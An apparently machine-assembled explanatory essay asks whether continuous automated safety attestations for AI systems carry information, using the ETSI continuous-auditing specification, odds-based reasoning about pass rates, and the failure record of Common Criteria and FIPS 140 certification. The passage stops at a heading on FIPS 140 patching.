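# Would continuous automated safety attestations for AI systems mean anything?

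## What a continuous automated safety attestation is and when it tells a reader anything

A continuous automated safety attestation is a statement that an AI system meets certain safety requirements. Software generates it on a schedule or at each new release, and the system's developer publishes it. For example, a company might run the same tests on its chatbot every week and post the results on a web page, with the overall status at the top. The idea combines two older practices. Manufacturers have long declared that their products meet a standard, or paid an outside body to confirm it, and software teams have long run automatic tests on each new version of their code. Some AI developers already publish the results of safety tests on their models, and in January 2026 a European standards body set out a general method for turning such tests into a continually updated statement of compliance.

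Continuous automated attestations are appealing because AI systems change often, outsiders can see little of how companies build them, and a thorough examination by independent experts takes time and money. A report updated automatically every week would be cheap and current. But whether a user or regulator could learn anything about safety from it depends on who chose the tests and the pass mark, and on how often an unsafe system would pass anyway.

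### Attestation, audit, self-assessment and certification

Most of the vocabulary comes from product standards. An attestation is a statement that a product or system meets stated requirements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, the statement must follow a decision that the evidence is sufficient, and it does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. In an audit, which can come before an attestation, an auditor gathers information about the system and judges objectively how far it meets requirements written before the audit began.

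In a self-assessment, a party assesses itself. Under ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control counts as the developer, so the consultant's assessment is also a self-assessment. Certification is an attestation by an outside body after an evaluation against a published standard. That body must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the product as a user.

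In discussions of AI, "attestation" can mean a developer's statement about its own system or an outside body's opinion of it. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a technical sense from computer security, in which a machine sends a remote party evidence about its own state, often signed by its hardware. Such a signature can prove that a particular test program ran, but not that the program was a good test.

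The meaning of "audit" varies just as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous verification by a third party with deep access to non-public information about the most capable systems and the companies behind them. A report generated by a developer's own software would not meet that definition, even if it were called an audit.

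### The ETSI specification

The most detailed blueprint for continuous assessment so far is *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), published by ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union recognises. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin institute that played a key role in writing it, presents it in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* as the first specification for tracking legal requirements on AI continuously and automatically. No law requires companies to use the method, but ETSI offers it as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which lets many developers of high-risk systems assess themselves. ETSI expects future European standards to call for continuous assessment.

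In the first step, scoping, the developer collects every requirement that applies to its system from legislation, technical standards, customer contracts and its own policies, and merges them into one document. When requirements conflict, binding law has the highest priority and internal policy the lowest.

Next the developer turns these requirements into things that software can measure, a step that ETSI calls operationalization and describes as the cornerstone of the method. The developer starts with broad qualities such as accuracy or privacy, identifies specific risks to them, and sets a requirement for each risk. Each requirement then gets a metric, a threshold (the value at which a result turns from pass to fail) and a measurement procedure. The result is a machine-readable file that configures all the later steps. If the developer accepts a risk instead of mitigating it, that risk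 drops out of the assessment, and later reports will contain no test for it.

From then on the cycle is automatic. Software gathers evidence from logs, model weights, data samples and test results, compares each measurement with its threshold, and issues a report that marks the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. A failure calls for corrective action, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked. A new round starts on a schedule, whenever the developer deploys a new model, or when something looks wrong, such as a sudden change in the incoming data. If a company builds on another firm's model, its software can also query that supplier's conformity status and include it in the company's own report, so one automatic pass can depend on another.

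What happens to the report depends on which of three paths the developer follows.

| Path | Who sets the metrics and thresholds | Who judges the results | Who issues the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third-party assessment | Developer; the outside body verifies or formally accepts them | Outside body | Usually the outside body |
| Certification | Developer; the certification body verifies or formally accepts them | Accredited certification body | The same certification body |

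On the certification path, ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the certifier's computers renew or revoke based on the developer's evidence as it arrives, without waiting for an annual visit. However, the developer defines the scope and leads the choice of metrics on every path, and its own infrastructure produces the evidence.

*Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes a forerunner of ETSI's specification, and Jürgen Großmann now chairs ETSI's working group on AI. The paper says that a company's declaration about itself earns less trust than an outside audit because of the conflict of interest, and that a company can alter evidence collected by its own machines. Its design therefore has three separate parties: the company, an auditor and a certification body. The auditor would inspect the set-up and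 take a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and settings, so that any later change would show. Sensitive steps could run in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. Under ETSI's self-assessment path, the developer fills all three roles.

An earlier version of the method was tried in cloud security, on two services that banks and regulators used to exchange sensitive personal data. Software collected the evidence and a certifying body issued a certificate. Knoblauch and Großmann say this confirmed that the approach is technically workable, but workability doesn't show that an insecure service would have lost its certificate. They also concede that automation meant cutting back some aspects of the quality assessment. Their newer paper, *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026), extends the approach to general-purpose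 AI models, with software that checks capability and risk thresholds and keeps a declaration of conformity continuously valid.

### The case against the annual audit

ETSI's main argument is that an ordinary audit covers a system at only one point in time. When it announced the specification, ETSI (2026) called such audits "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data. If an auditor examines a model with particular settings in March, customers may be using a different model or different settings by September.

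Others with no stake in the specification agree. *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026) quotes a letter from Australia's financial regulator, which had reviewed how large banks, insurers and pension trustees use AI. The regulator found that they relied on occasional, sample-based checks of models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time", and that few had continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper outside scrutiny than ETSI does, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the underlying assumptions fail. They also favour automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour through its public interface, and periodic expert review of things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture.

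Repetition has a further merit that is easy to overlook. Even a poor instrument can reveal change. If a scanner reliably catches half of all leaks, and its reading jumps from 0.3% to 0.9% after an update, then leaks really have tripled, although both readings are too low. A developer that runs such a scan every week will learn of the problem months before an annual auditor would. (The inference fails if the update also changed how the leaks look, so that the scanner now catches a different share of them.)

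ETSI's argument is therefore sound but limited. Repeating an audit frequently helps keep its results current, but they can still mislead if the audit measures the wrong thing.

### A worked example: 0.3% and "conformant"

An example in an annex to the ETSI specification illustrates the difficulty. A fictional company, ACME, uses an AI assistant to read and summarise customer-support tickets and draft replies for human staff. Names, email addresses or phone numbers could end up in the summaries or system logs, in breach of European privacy law.

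ACME's compliance department requires "No clear-text PII in answers or logs", where PII stands for personally identifiable information. The quality engineers turn this into a metric, the proportion of outputs and log entries with *detected* personal information, with a limit of 0.5%. The team that operates ACME's machine-learning systems then chooses the detector, which combines a model that recognises names with a search for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. The detector scans the logs and a sample of the outputs every week and after each deployment. In the July 2025 report, the measured rate is 0.3%, the status is "pass" and the system is "conformant". The report also cites the relevant articles of the AI Act and the privacy law.

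The compliance department banned leaks of personal data, but the report permits them in up to one output in 200. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is ideal but often impractical, because detectors raise false alarms, and that ACME's engineering team documented a leak rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. False alarms are a good reason to have a person review the flagged cases, or to estimate the false-alarm rate and subtract it, but they don't justify tolerating genuine leaks. The engineers who judged the risk acceptable also work for the company whose product is being tested. If the assistant produces 100,000 outputs a month and the alarms are genuine, a rate of 0.3% means 300 outputs containing personal data.

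The choice of detector matters as much as the limit. The metric counts only what the detector finds, so the true rate is the measured rate divided by the share of leaks that the detector catches:

true leak rate = 0.3% ÷ 0.5 = 0.6%

If the detector finds only half the leaks, a reading of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.6%, which is above the limit, and ACME's system could leak in up to 1% of outputs and still pass. At the same reading, the true rate would exceed the limit with any detector that catches less than 60% of leaks. False alarms have the opposite effect and could mean that the true rate is below 0.3%. A reader cannot tell whether the true rate is higher or lower than the reading, because the example gives neither the share of leaks the detector catches nor its false alarm rate.

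It also doesn't give the sample size. Three flagged outputs in 1,000 would produce the same 0.3%, but the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 0.9%, well past the limit. Thirty flagged outputs in 10,000 would narrow that range to roughly 0.2% to 0.4%.

The specification does require developers to justify each threshold by the system's intended use and context, identify the known sources of uncertainty in their measurements, and cover any AI inside the testing tool, which would include ACME's name-recognition model. The annex is illustrative and not binding, so its omissions don't exempt developers from these rules. Still, ETSI chose this case to demonstrate a successful pass, and a member of the public would have little chance of spotting the gaps. ACME marks the description of its detector as confidential. Under ETSI's scheme, end users get "public summaries",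 regulators get the conformity status, the deviations and the mapping to legal requirements, and outside assessors get the test protocols and results.

A companion example in the same annex, in which the system fails its check, is more encouraging. A retailer's forecasting model depends on live sales data resembling its training data, and ACME's analytics business measures the difference with a standard index. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.25 signal a major shift. The team sets its alarm at 0.20, the reading is 0.27, and the report marks the system "non-conformant (temporary)" with a deadline for retraining the model. This example has three advantages that few AI safety questions share: an outside convention constrains the threshold, the quantity is easy to measure, and the client loses money if the alarm fails to go off.

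The gap between a requirement and its metric also appears outside ETSI's work. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes machine-readable safety claims that stay with an AI system throughout development and automatically block a release that breaks the rules. In one illustration, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents counts as "truthful" if its data carry a certificate of accuracy and its search component retrieves relevant documents well enough. Neither condition involves checking whether the system's answers are true. A dashboard with a green light beside "truthful" would therefore mislead nearly everyone who saw it, even though it would be accurate under that definition.

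The automatic cycle cannot check such translations, so somebody has to. Brown, who runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in the answer, rightly points out that ETSI's method depends on a one-time review in which stakeholders approve the metrics and thresholds before the cycle starts. Without that review, Brown writes, the cycle is "a confident report writer with no warrant". But Brown is perhaps too generous in reading the specification as making the outside auditor responsible for this review. ETSI requires the auditor, "where applicable", to verify *or formally accept* what the developer has defined. An auditor who accepted ACME's limit and its detector without testing either would arguably satisfy that clause. Brundage and colleagues ask for considerably more. They want auditors to be able to set the metrics and criteria themselves.

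### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Suppose that a reader knows none of these details and sees only that a system passed. What the reader can learn from this depends on a comparison. A pass informs only as far as safe systems pass more often than unsafe ones. If both pass equally often, the result carries no information, however sophisticated the test. In terms of odds:

odds of "safe" after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of safe systems ÷ pass rate of unsafe systems)

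Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI systems are safe, and 99% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones pass a test. These numbers are invented, but tests that nearly every system passes are not unusual. The systems that pass include 792 safe ones and 180 unsafe ones, so 81.5% of them are safe. A reader who was 80% confident that a system was safe before seeing it pass should be 81.5% confident afterwards.

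A failure should change the reader's confidence much more than a pass. Only 8 safe systems fail, compared with 20 unsafe ones, so confidence in a system that failed should drop from 80% to about 29%. But failures are also the results developers have most reason to withhold. If developers may quietly rerun the test after a failure and publish the better result, 99.99% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones will have a pass to show (assuming the two attempts are independent), and a pass will raise the reader's confidence only to 80.2%.

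The best argument for continuous attestation is that repeated passes add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Each independent pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 1.1, so a year of weekly passes would raise odds of 4 to 1 to about 568 to 1, and the reader could be 99.8% confident. An unsafe system with a 10% chance of failing each week would almost certainly fail at some point in the year, and fewer than one in 200 such systems would pass every week.

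The weekly results will usually not be independent. A scan with the same detector and the same limit will miss the same kinds of leak in week 52 as in week 1. Suppose 90% of unsafe systems pass because the test never looks for their kind of flaw. Those systems will pass every week, and so will a safe system that passed once. The 51 later passes then add no information, and the reader's confidence after 52 runs is still 81.5%, as it was after the first.

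Real tests will lie somewhere in between, but even a partial blind spot limits how confident repeated passes can make a reader. If a test can never catch half of the unsafe systems, no number of passes can more than double the odds that a system is safe. A reader who starts out 80% confident can never get beyond 89% this way. Going higher requires a different test, preferably one that the developer did not design.

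In practice, readers don't have the two pass rates. The rate for unsafe systems is especially hard to find because it requires knowing which systems were unsafe all along. The best available evidence is the historical record of how often products with a certificate or a clean report later turned out to have serious flaws, and whether products without one did any worse.

### Why sellers may want a test that everyone passes

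There is also an economic reason to expect the pass rate of unsafe systems to be high. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of markets in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the used cars on sale are worth $2,000 to a buyer, half are worth $1,000, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A sensible buyer offers at most $1,500. If the owners of good cars will not sell for less than $1,800, they leave the market. Only the bad cars, or "lemons", remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

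Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers, who know more about their systems than their customers do. A careful developer bears the cost of its precautions, while a careless one can make similar claims for less. Both therefore have a motive to seek a safety badge, the careful developer to stand out and the careless one to hide the difference. If a badge is cheap and almost any system can earn it, both will get it, and buyers still won't be able to tell them apart. Some buyers will take the badge at face value anyway, which makes it worth having for the careless developer.

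A badge distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one only if it is harder for the unsafe system's developer to earn. A high price does not achieve this if both developers pay the same amount and both pass.

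## Common Criteria: expensive evaluations and certified products with serious flaws

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. Governments created it in the 1990s by merging the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" with European and Canadian standards. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had passed by November 2023. An outside laboratory does the evaluation and a government body checks its work, so the scheme avoids the most obvious weakness of a self-assessment. An evaluation also costs far more than a weekly automated test. Yet researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in certified products, including some certified at high levels.

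### How a product earns a certificate

The vendor starts by writing a security target, which describes the product, its intended security functions, the environment in which it will run and the level of scrutiny the vendor wants. The vendor can write the requirements itself or take them from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one class of products. The vendor then picks an accredited commercial laboratory, negotiates a price and pays. The laboratory studies the vendor's documents, tests the product against the security target and writes a confidential evaluation report.

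In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), managed by the National Security Agency (NSA), reviews the laboratory's work, publishes a shorter validation report and issues the certificate. *Information Assurance* (2006) describes this process. It is a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Since July 2002, federal policy has required evaluated products in national security systems, so vendors that want to sell products for these systems have good reason to take part. In 2006, 22 countries accepted one another's certificates up to the fourth of the seven levels.

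These levels, called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), set how closely evaluators examine a product. The table combines GAO's descriptions of the levels with the number of products at each level in a US list published in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007).

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Products in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests against a specification; a check of the user guidance | 5 |
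| EAL2 | Also covers the product's structure; low to moderate assurance | 90 |
| EAL3 | Evaluators confirm some of the vendor's test results; the vendor shows that it looked for obvious vulnerabilities | 33 |
| EAL4 | Also covers the design; evaluators look for obvious vulnerabilities themselves | 53 |
| EAL5 | Rigorous development; the product must resist attackers of moderate ability | 3 |
| EAL6 | Partly formal verification of the design; the product must resist highly able attackers | 0 |
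| EAL7 | Formal design; evaluators confirm all of the vendor's test results | 2 |

A higher level means more scrutiny of the claims in the security target but doesn't make those claims any broader. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the example of a buyer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could build a program that very reliably paints it red and have it evaluated at EAL4, and the certificate would be correct even though the program would be useless to that buyer.

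### Windows 2000 and the friendly network

Shapiro was writing about the EAL4 certificate that Microsoft obtained for Windows 2000 in October 2002. Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, the contractor SAIC carried it out, and the Aerospace Corporation monitored SAIC for the US scheme, according to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002).

The evaluators checked Windows against the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), whose requirements derive from a 1985 edition of the Orange Book. The NSA wrote the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It did not intend the profile for use against determined and well-funded attackers. It also assumed that administrators would be neither careless nor hostile, and that one management would control every other computer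 the system communicated with. The last assumption is false for an office PC that people use to open outside web pages.

Shapiro said this meant that buyers shouldn't connect the computer to the internet or use it for email, and should install software only if they completely trusted its developer. Few people used Windows that way. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions of dollars on documents showing that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

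The NSA had set EAL3 as the level for this profile, but Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at EAL4. In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) doubted that the profile could support an EAL4 rating, but allowed that Microsoft's additions to it might explain the result. Even if the rating was proper, the extra level mostly meant that evaluators examined the same modest claims more closely.

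Shapiro overstated one point when he claimed that evaluators at EAL4 need not examine the software at all. Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by quoting the official evaluation manual, which tells evaluators to analyse a sample of the code, run their own tests and check that the product resists attackers of low ability. The Windows evaluators installed the product in five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, and wrote further tests for areas that Microsoft had neglected.

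But Jarvis agreed that the profile was too weak for a computer on the internet, and replied that nobody had said otherwise. On this view, buyers misuse the standard when they compare products by level alone, without reading the security targets. That is a fair defence of the standard, but it means that the certificate is informative only to the few readers who will work through a long technical document, while vendors can easily advertise "EAL4" by itself. ACME's "conformant" status has the same drawback.

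The certificate was also little help in choosing between operating systems. Shapiro, who was developing a much more ambitious research system, conceded that this profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems and that systems such as Linux could do no better under it.

### What the money buys

GAO collected sample prices and durations of EAL2 to EAL4 evaluations from laboratories, and its charts extend to $350,000 and 25 months. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reported that a typical evaluation took two years and cost $250,000. According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, lecture notes from the University of Texas, an EAL2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. The most recent estimate, in *Chain of trust*, is that most evaluations cost hundreds of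 thousands of euros.

Vendors must pay the laboratory's fee and also produce the required documents before testing can begin. Laboratory officials told GAO that producing the documents took vendors about six months on average.

Evaluations do have some benefits for vendors and buyers. NIAP officials said evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed software. Of 18 federal agencies that answered the question, 15 reported some benefit from buying evaluated products, most often help in deciding what to buy.

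However, the rules let a vendor withdraw a feature from the evaluation when the laboratory finds a flaw in it, and the vendor must fix flaws only in the features that remain. A product could therefore go on sale with both the flaw and the certificate, and a buyer would have to compare the security target with the product to notice that the feature was excluded from the evaluation.

Much of the effort goes into documents. One laboratory told GAO that it had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Alan Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Route Fifty that evaluators were "testing the paperwork" and not the product at all, although the Windows evaluation did test the product. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at Symantec, made a similar complaint, saying that the company was "just going through the motions".

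Evaluators spend much of their time on evidence about the development process because Common Criteria is based on the assumption that a sound process will usually produce a secure product. The standard also has to fit almost any product, and vendors have even used it for devices that identify household rubbish bins. A standard that general can prescribe the contents of a design document much more easily than it can prescribe how to attack each kind of product. Evaluators also rely on documents because most vendors will not let outsiders read their source code freely. According to Shapiro, even the highest levels require evaluators only to show that the code corresponds to its specification, not to search it for bugs.

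The slow pace also left the approved list out of date. Ten of the agencies told GAO that the products on it were not the latest versions. A certificate covers one fixed version, so even a security patch can leave the product uncertified. Buyers often had to choose between an old certified product and a current uncertified one. ETSI's complaint about audits that cover a single point in time is fully justified here, and automated re-testing of each new version would have been a real improvement.

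### ROCA: a flaw inside the certified part

A certificate can leave things out, as the one for Windows 2000 did. Evaluators can also miss a defect in the component they certify, which happened with chips made by the German company Infineon.

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. A device chooses two large prime numbers at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product in its public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the device's signatures, but only somebody who knows the primes can create them. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from their product. Infineon supplied a software library that generated RSA keys on its chips, but the primes it chose followed a pattern that made it feasible to work them out at common key lengths. Researchers disclosed the flaw, called ROCA (CVE-2017-15361), in 2017.

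*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) traces the history of the certificates through public documents. In 2012 Germany's certification body issued certificates for two versions of an Infineon security chip. Both certificates list version 1.02.013 of the RSA library among the chip's components. The certified product therefore included the faulty code, and the evaluation did not reveal the weakness in its keys.

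Other companies then built on Infineon's chips and obtained certificates of their own. In such a "composite" evaluation, the laboratory typically assesses the chip first and then the application that runs on it. This avoids repeated work, but a flaw that one laboratory misses in the chip can pass into every product built on it. The chip in Estonia's national identity cards, which had a French certificate from 2013, was a different Infineon model with the same library.

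The researchers told Infineon before they told the public, but not every affected government got a clear warning. On 20 June 2017, an Austrian e-health provider's incident report went to all EU member states. It named two affected card products and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon, and it mentioned a weakness in an unnamed cryptographic library. Estonia's government could not tell from the report that its own cards were affected. It found out at the beginning of September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with those cards.

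Public disclosure left it unclear which products were affected. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database listed the version of the library, but the affected products it named were mainly laptops with Infineon's security chips, even though most of Infineon's smartcards had the same flaw. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the entry and found another 119 that refer to one of those 16, although a reference doesn't prove that a product contains the faulty code.

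Automated tests are good at finding further instances of a known problem, but discovering ROCA took original research, which repeated testing would not have replaced. Once researchers knew the pattern, anyone could recognise a vulnerable device from the statistical properties of its public keys, without opening the chip or seeing the code. A program could have run this check every day from 2012 onwards, but nobody would have thought to write it before the flaw was discovered.

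Composite evaluations resemble ETSI's method, in which an error in a supplier's status would spread automatically to every report that relies on it. Products certified under Common Criteria already depend heavily on one another. *Chain of trust* found that an average smartcard relies on the security functions of nearly two other certified products, and identified about a dozen components on which at least 10% of all certified products depend. The German and Dutch certification bodies limit the risk by requiring that the oldest certificate in a chain of dependencies be re-evaluated every 18 months.

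### Secrets that leak through timing

Besides the chips affected by ROCA, several certified chips turned out to leak secret keys through a side channel, which is a physical trace of a calculation, such as how long it takes or the electromagnetic signal it gives off.

The TPM-Fail vulnerability, from 2019, affected a security chip made by STMicroelectronics. The chip had certificates under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, a separate scheme for cryptographic products. Its signing time depended on secret values, so an attacker who timed many signatures could work out the key. The discoverers named one affected Common Criteria certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

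Minerva, a group of similar flaws disclosed in the same year, included a certified smartcard called Athena IDProtect. The card used a certified cryptographic toolbox from Atmel. The toolbox's security target described a "secure" set of functions and a "fast" set, and made clear that the fast set had no protection against certain side-channel attacks. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. Atmel's certificate was accurate, and the failure came from how another certified product used the toolbox.

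EUCLEAK, disclosed in 2024, again involved Infineon's cryptographic library. An attacker with physical access to a device and the right measuring equipment could recover a secret signing key from the device's electromagnetic emissions. This attack is much harder than ROCA, which needs only a public key, but resistance to physical attack is one of the main reasons people buy secure chips.

The scheme deserves some credit for publishing certification documents, which helped skilled outsiders trace these problems even where the evaluation itself had failed. The researchers who discovered Minerva used them to identify the affected card and the probable cause. Another group, which attacked the chip in Google's Titan security key, used certification reports to find similar smartcards to practise on.

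### How often certified products have known flaws

The best evidence of how common failures are comes from *sec-certs*, which covered every certificate on the official Common Criteria portal (1,631 active and 3,725 archived) rather than a handful of famous failures. Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that downloads the certification documents, extracts product names, versions and requirements, and compares them with the National Vulnerability Database. A database entry counted as a match if it had the same vendor, a compatible version number and a sufficiently similar product name. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

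The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 of the 5,356 certificates, or about 7%. Of these, 88 were active and 274 were archived. The other 93% were not necessarily sound, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database's catalogue and could not check the rest. Among those 684, about 53% had a known vulnerability. That is probably too high an estimate for certified products overall, since products often enter the catalogue because somebody has reported a flaw in them. Smartcards, the largest category of certified product, hardly appear in the database.

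About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification date. The other 41% were already public by then, but vendors may have already fixed some of them, since a vendor can patch a product without changing the version number that the software uses for matching. The most common flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it, and the overall pattern of flaw types resembled that of open-source software.

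Some vulnerabilities are also in parts of a product that the evaluation never covered. The study counts these too, reasonably, because users expect a certificate to apply to the whole product. One certified network camera's security target treated the local network as always trustworthy, so the evaluators probably never tested the connection an attacker would be most likely to use. In several updates to existing certificates, the vendor dismissed a known vulnerability as out of scope and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

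The study's most favourable result concerns the detailed requirements behind the levels. Janovsky and colleagues took nine families of requirements, such as test coverage, and checked whether products that met stricter versions had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (stricter requirements always go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the opposite of −1).

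| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |

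Stricter requirements were associated with less severe flaws, and the severity figures in the table are all unlikely to be due to chance. The table includes independent testing and vulnerability assessment, in which evaluators examine the product itself. It also includes configuration management, which means tracking exactly which components and versions make up a product. That is largely a matter of good records, so the critics' contempt for paperwork may go too far. Three other families of requirements showed no reliable link with severity. Two concern the objectives and requirements in the security target, and the third, which Microsoft had added to its Windows 2000 evaluation, covers procedures for fixing flaws.

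This is the main evidence in the scheme's favour, and it is modest. The correlation with severity is −0.35, which the researchers call strong, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation with the number of flaws is close to zero, and for the overall level, the figure that buyers see, it is indistinguishable from zero. The correlations don't adjust for the type of product or the vendor's resources, and a company that can afford a strict evaluation may write better software anyway. Because every product in the study had a certificate, the results cannot show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

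### Who chooses the laboratory

The standard explanation for weak evaluations is that the vendor selects and pays the evaluator. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) contrasts this with the scheme's origins. A 1970 report for the Defense Department recommended that experts inspect a computer system on behalf of the authority responsible for it. Under the Orange Book, the NSA did the evaluations itself. Common Criteria moved the work to commercial laboratories. A vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and a laboratory that wants repeat business has reason to oblige.

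Shapiro told Route Fifty that this was already happening, with vendors "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first would not give them what they wanted. Mutual recognition gave vendors more choice, because a certificate from one member country counted in the others. Paller alleged that some foreign laboratories were making a fortune because they were easier than American ones. Changing laboratories has the same effect as rerunning a failed test and publishing only the better result.

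As a defence against this, a government body grants the certificate instead of the laboratory, and it can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and they reported that stricter laboratories complained of losing business. This is testimony from well-placed critics. Neither they nor Shapiro compared the flaws in products from strict and lenient laboratories, so the size of the effect is unknown.

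The payment terminals that Murdoch and colleagues examined show what can happen without the government's check. Shops use these devices to read a customer's card and PIN. The relevant protection profile requires a terminal either to detect any attempt to add a PIN-recording device or to respond so that the PIN stays safe. The Ingenico i3300 did neither. An attacker could cut a small hole in its case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted card details and PINs. The recording device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

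Vendors advertised the i3300 as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the name of the laboratory and a copy of the report, but could get neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certification body had been involved. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran the arrangement and called the devices "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". Few shopkeepers or customers would have noticed the difference, and some vendors claimed certification anyway. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria, seemed to the researchers to have no interest in protecting the name.

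Strictly speaking, this was a failure of an imitation of Common Criteria, which suggests that the official signature has some value. It also shows how easily a seller can benefit from a scheme's reputation by choosing a similar word. The people who bore the risk had not chosen the laboratory. In fraud disputes, banks asked courts to treat certification as evidence against customers, often without disclosing the underlying reports.

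Shapiro's remedy was to make all the evidence public, including the source code, so that customers could confirm the results. Few commercial vendors would accept that. Janovsky and colleagues make a more practical proposal: laboratories should automate at least part of their tests and publish the tools and results so that others can repeat them. The purpose of automation would then be to check the laboratory's work, rather than to save the vendor the cost of hiring a laboratory.

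Audrey Dale, NIAP's director, acknowledged to Route Fifty that slow evaluations were "a huge problem", and pointed out that vendors could now submit only the changes in a new version for evaluation. atsec (2006), an accredited laboratory with an obvious interest in the matter, replied to GAO that evaluators could mitigate the problems GAO had reported and that atsec's own evaluations already dealt with some of them.

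NIAP had no figures on the most important question, whether evaluation made products more secure. GAO found in 2006 that the programme had never collected data on the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed. Officials blamed confidentiality agreements between the laboratories and vendors. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures, and the Defense Department agreed. In August 2010 NIAP was still not collecting them, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

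## FIPS 140: certificates that discourage patches, and tests that were successfully automated

FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and generates keys. It is much narrower than Common Criteria, and part of its testing is already automated: a government server sends test inputs and checks the outputs. The rest depends on documents and human reviewers, and for years that part gave users a reason to keep running software with known flaws.

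### What a validation covers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets technical standards, runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. As under Common Criteria, the vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report. The module's algorithms must first pass a separate test.

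A federal agency that has to encrypt its data must use validated cryptography, because NIST regards data encrypted with an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext".

A certificate covers one version of a module on the platforms it lists, normally for five years. It does not cover the product around the module, and NIST warns that there is no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. A vendor can still advertise the product as "FIPS 140-3 Inside". A vendor can also call a product "compliant" if it merely believes that the product meets the standard, but only "validated" means that a laboratory and the government have checked.

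### Patched or validated

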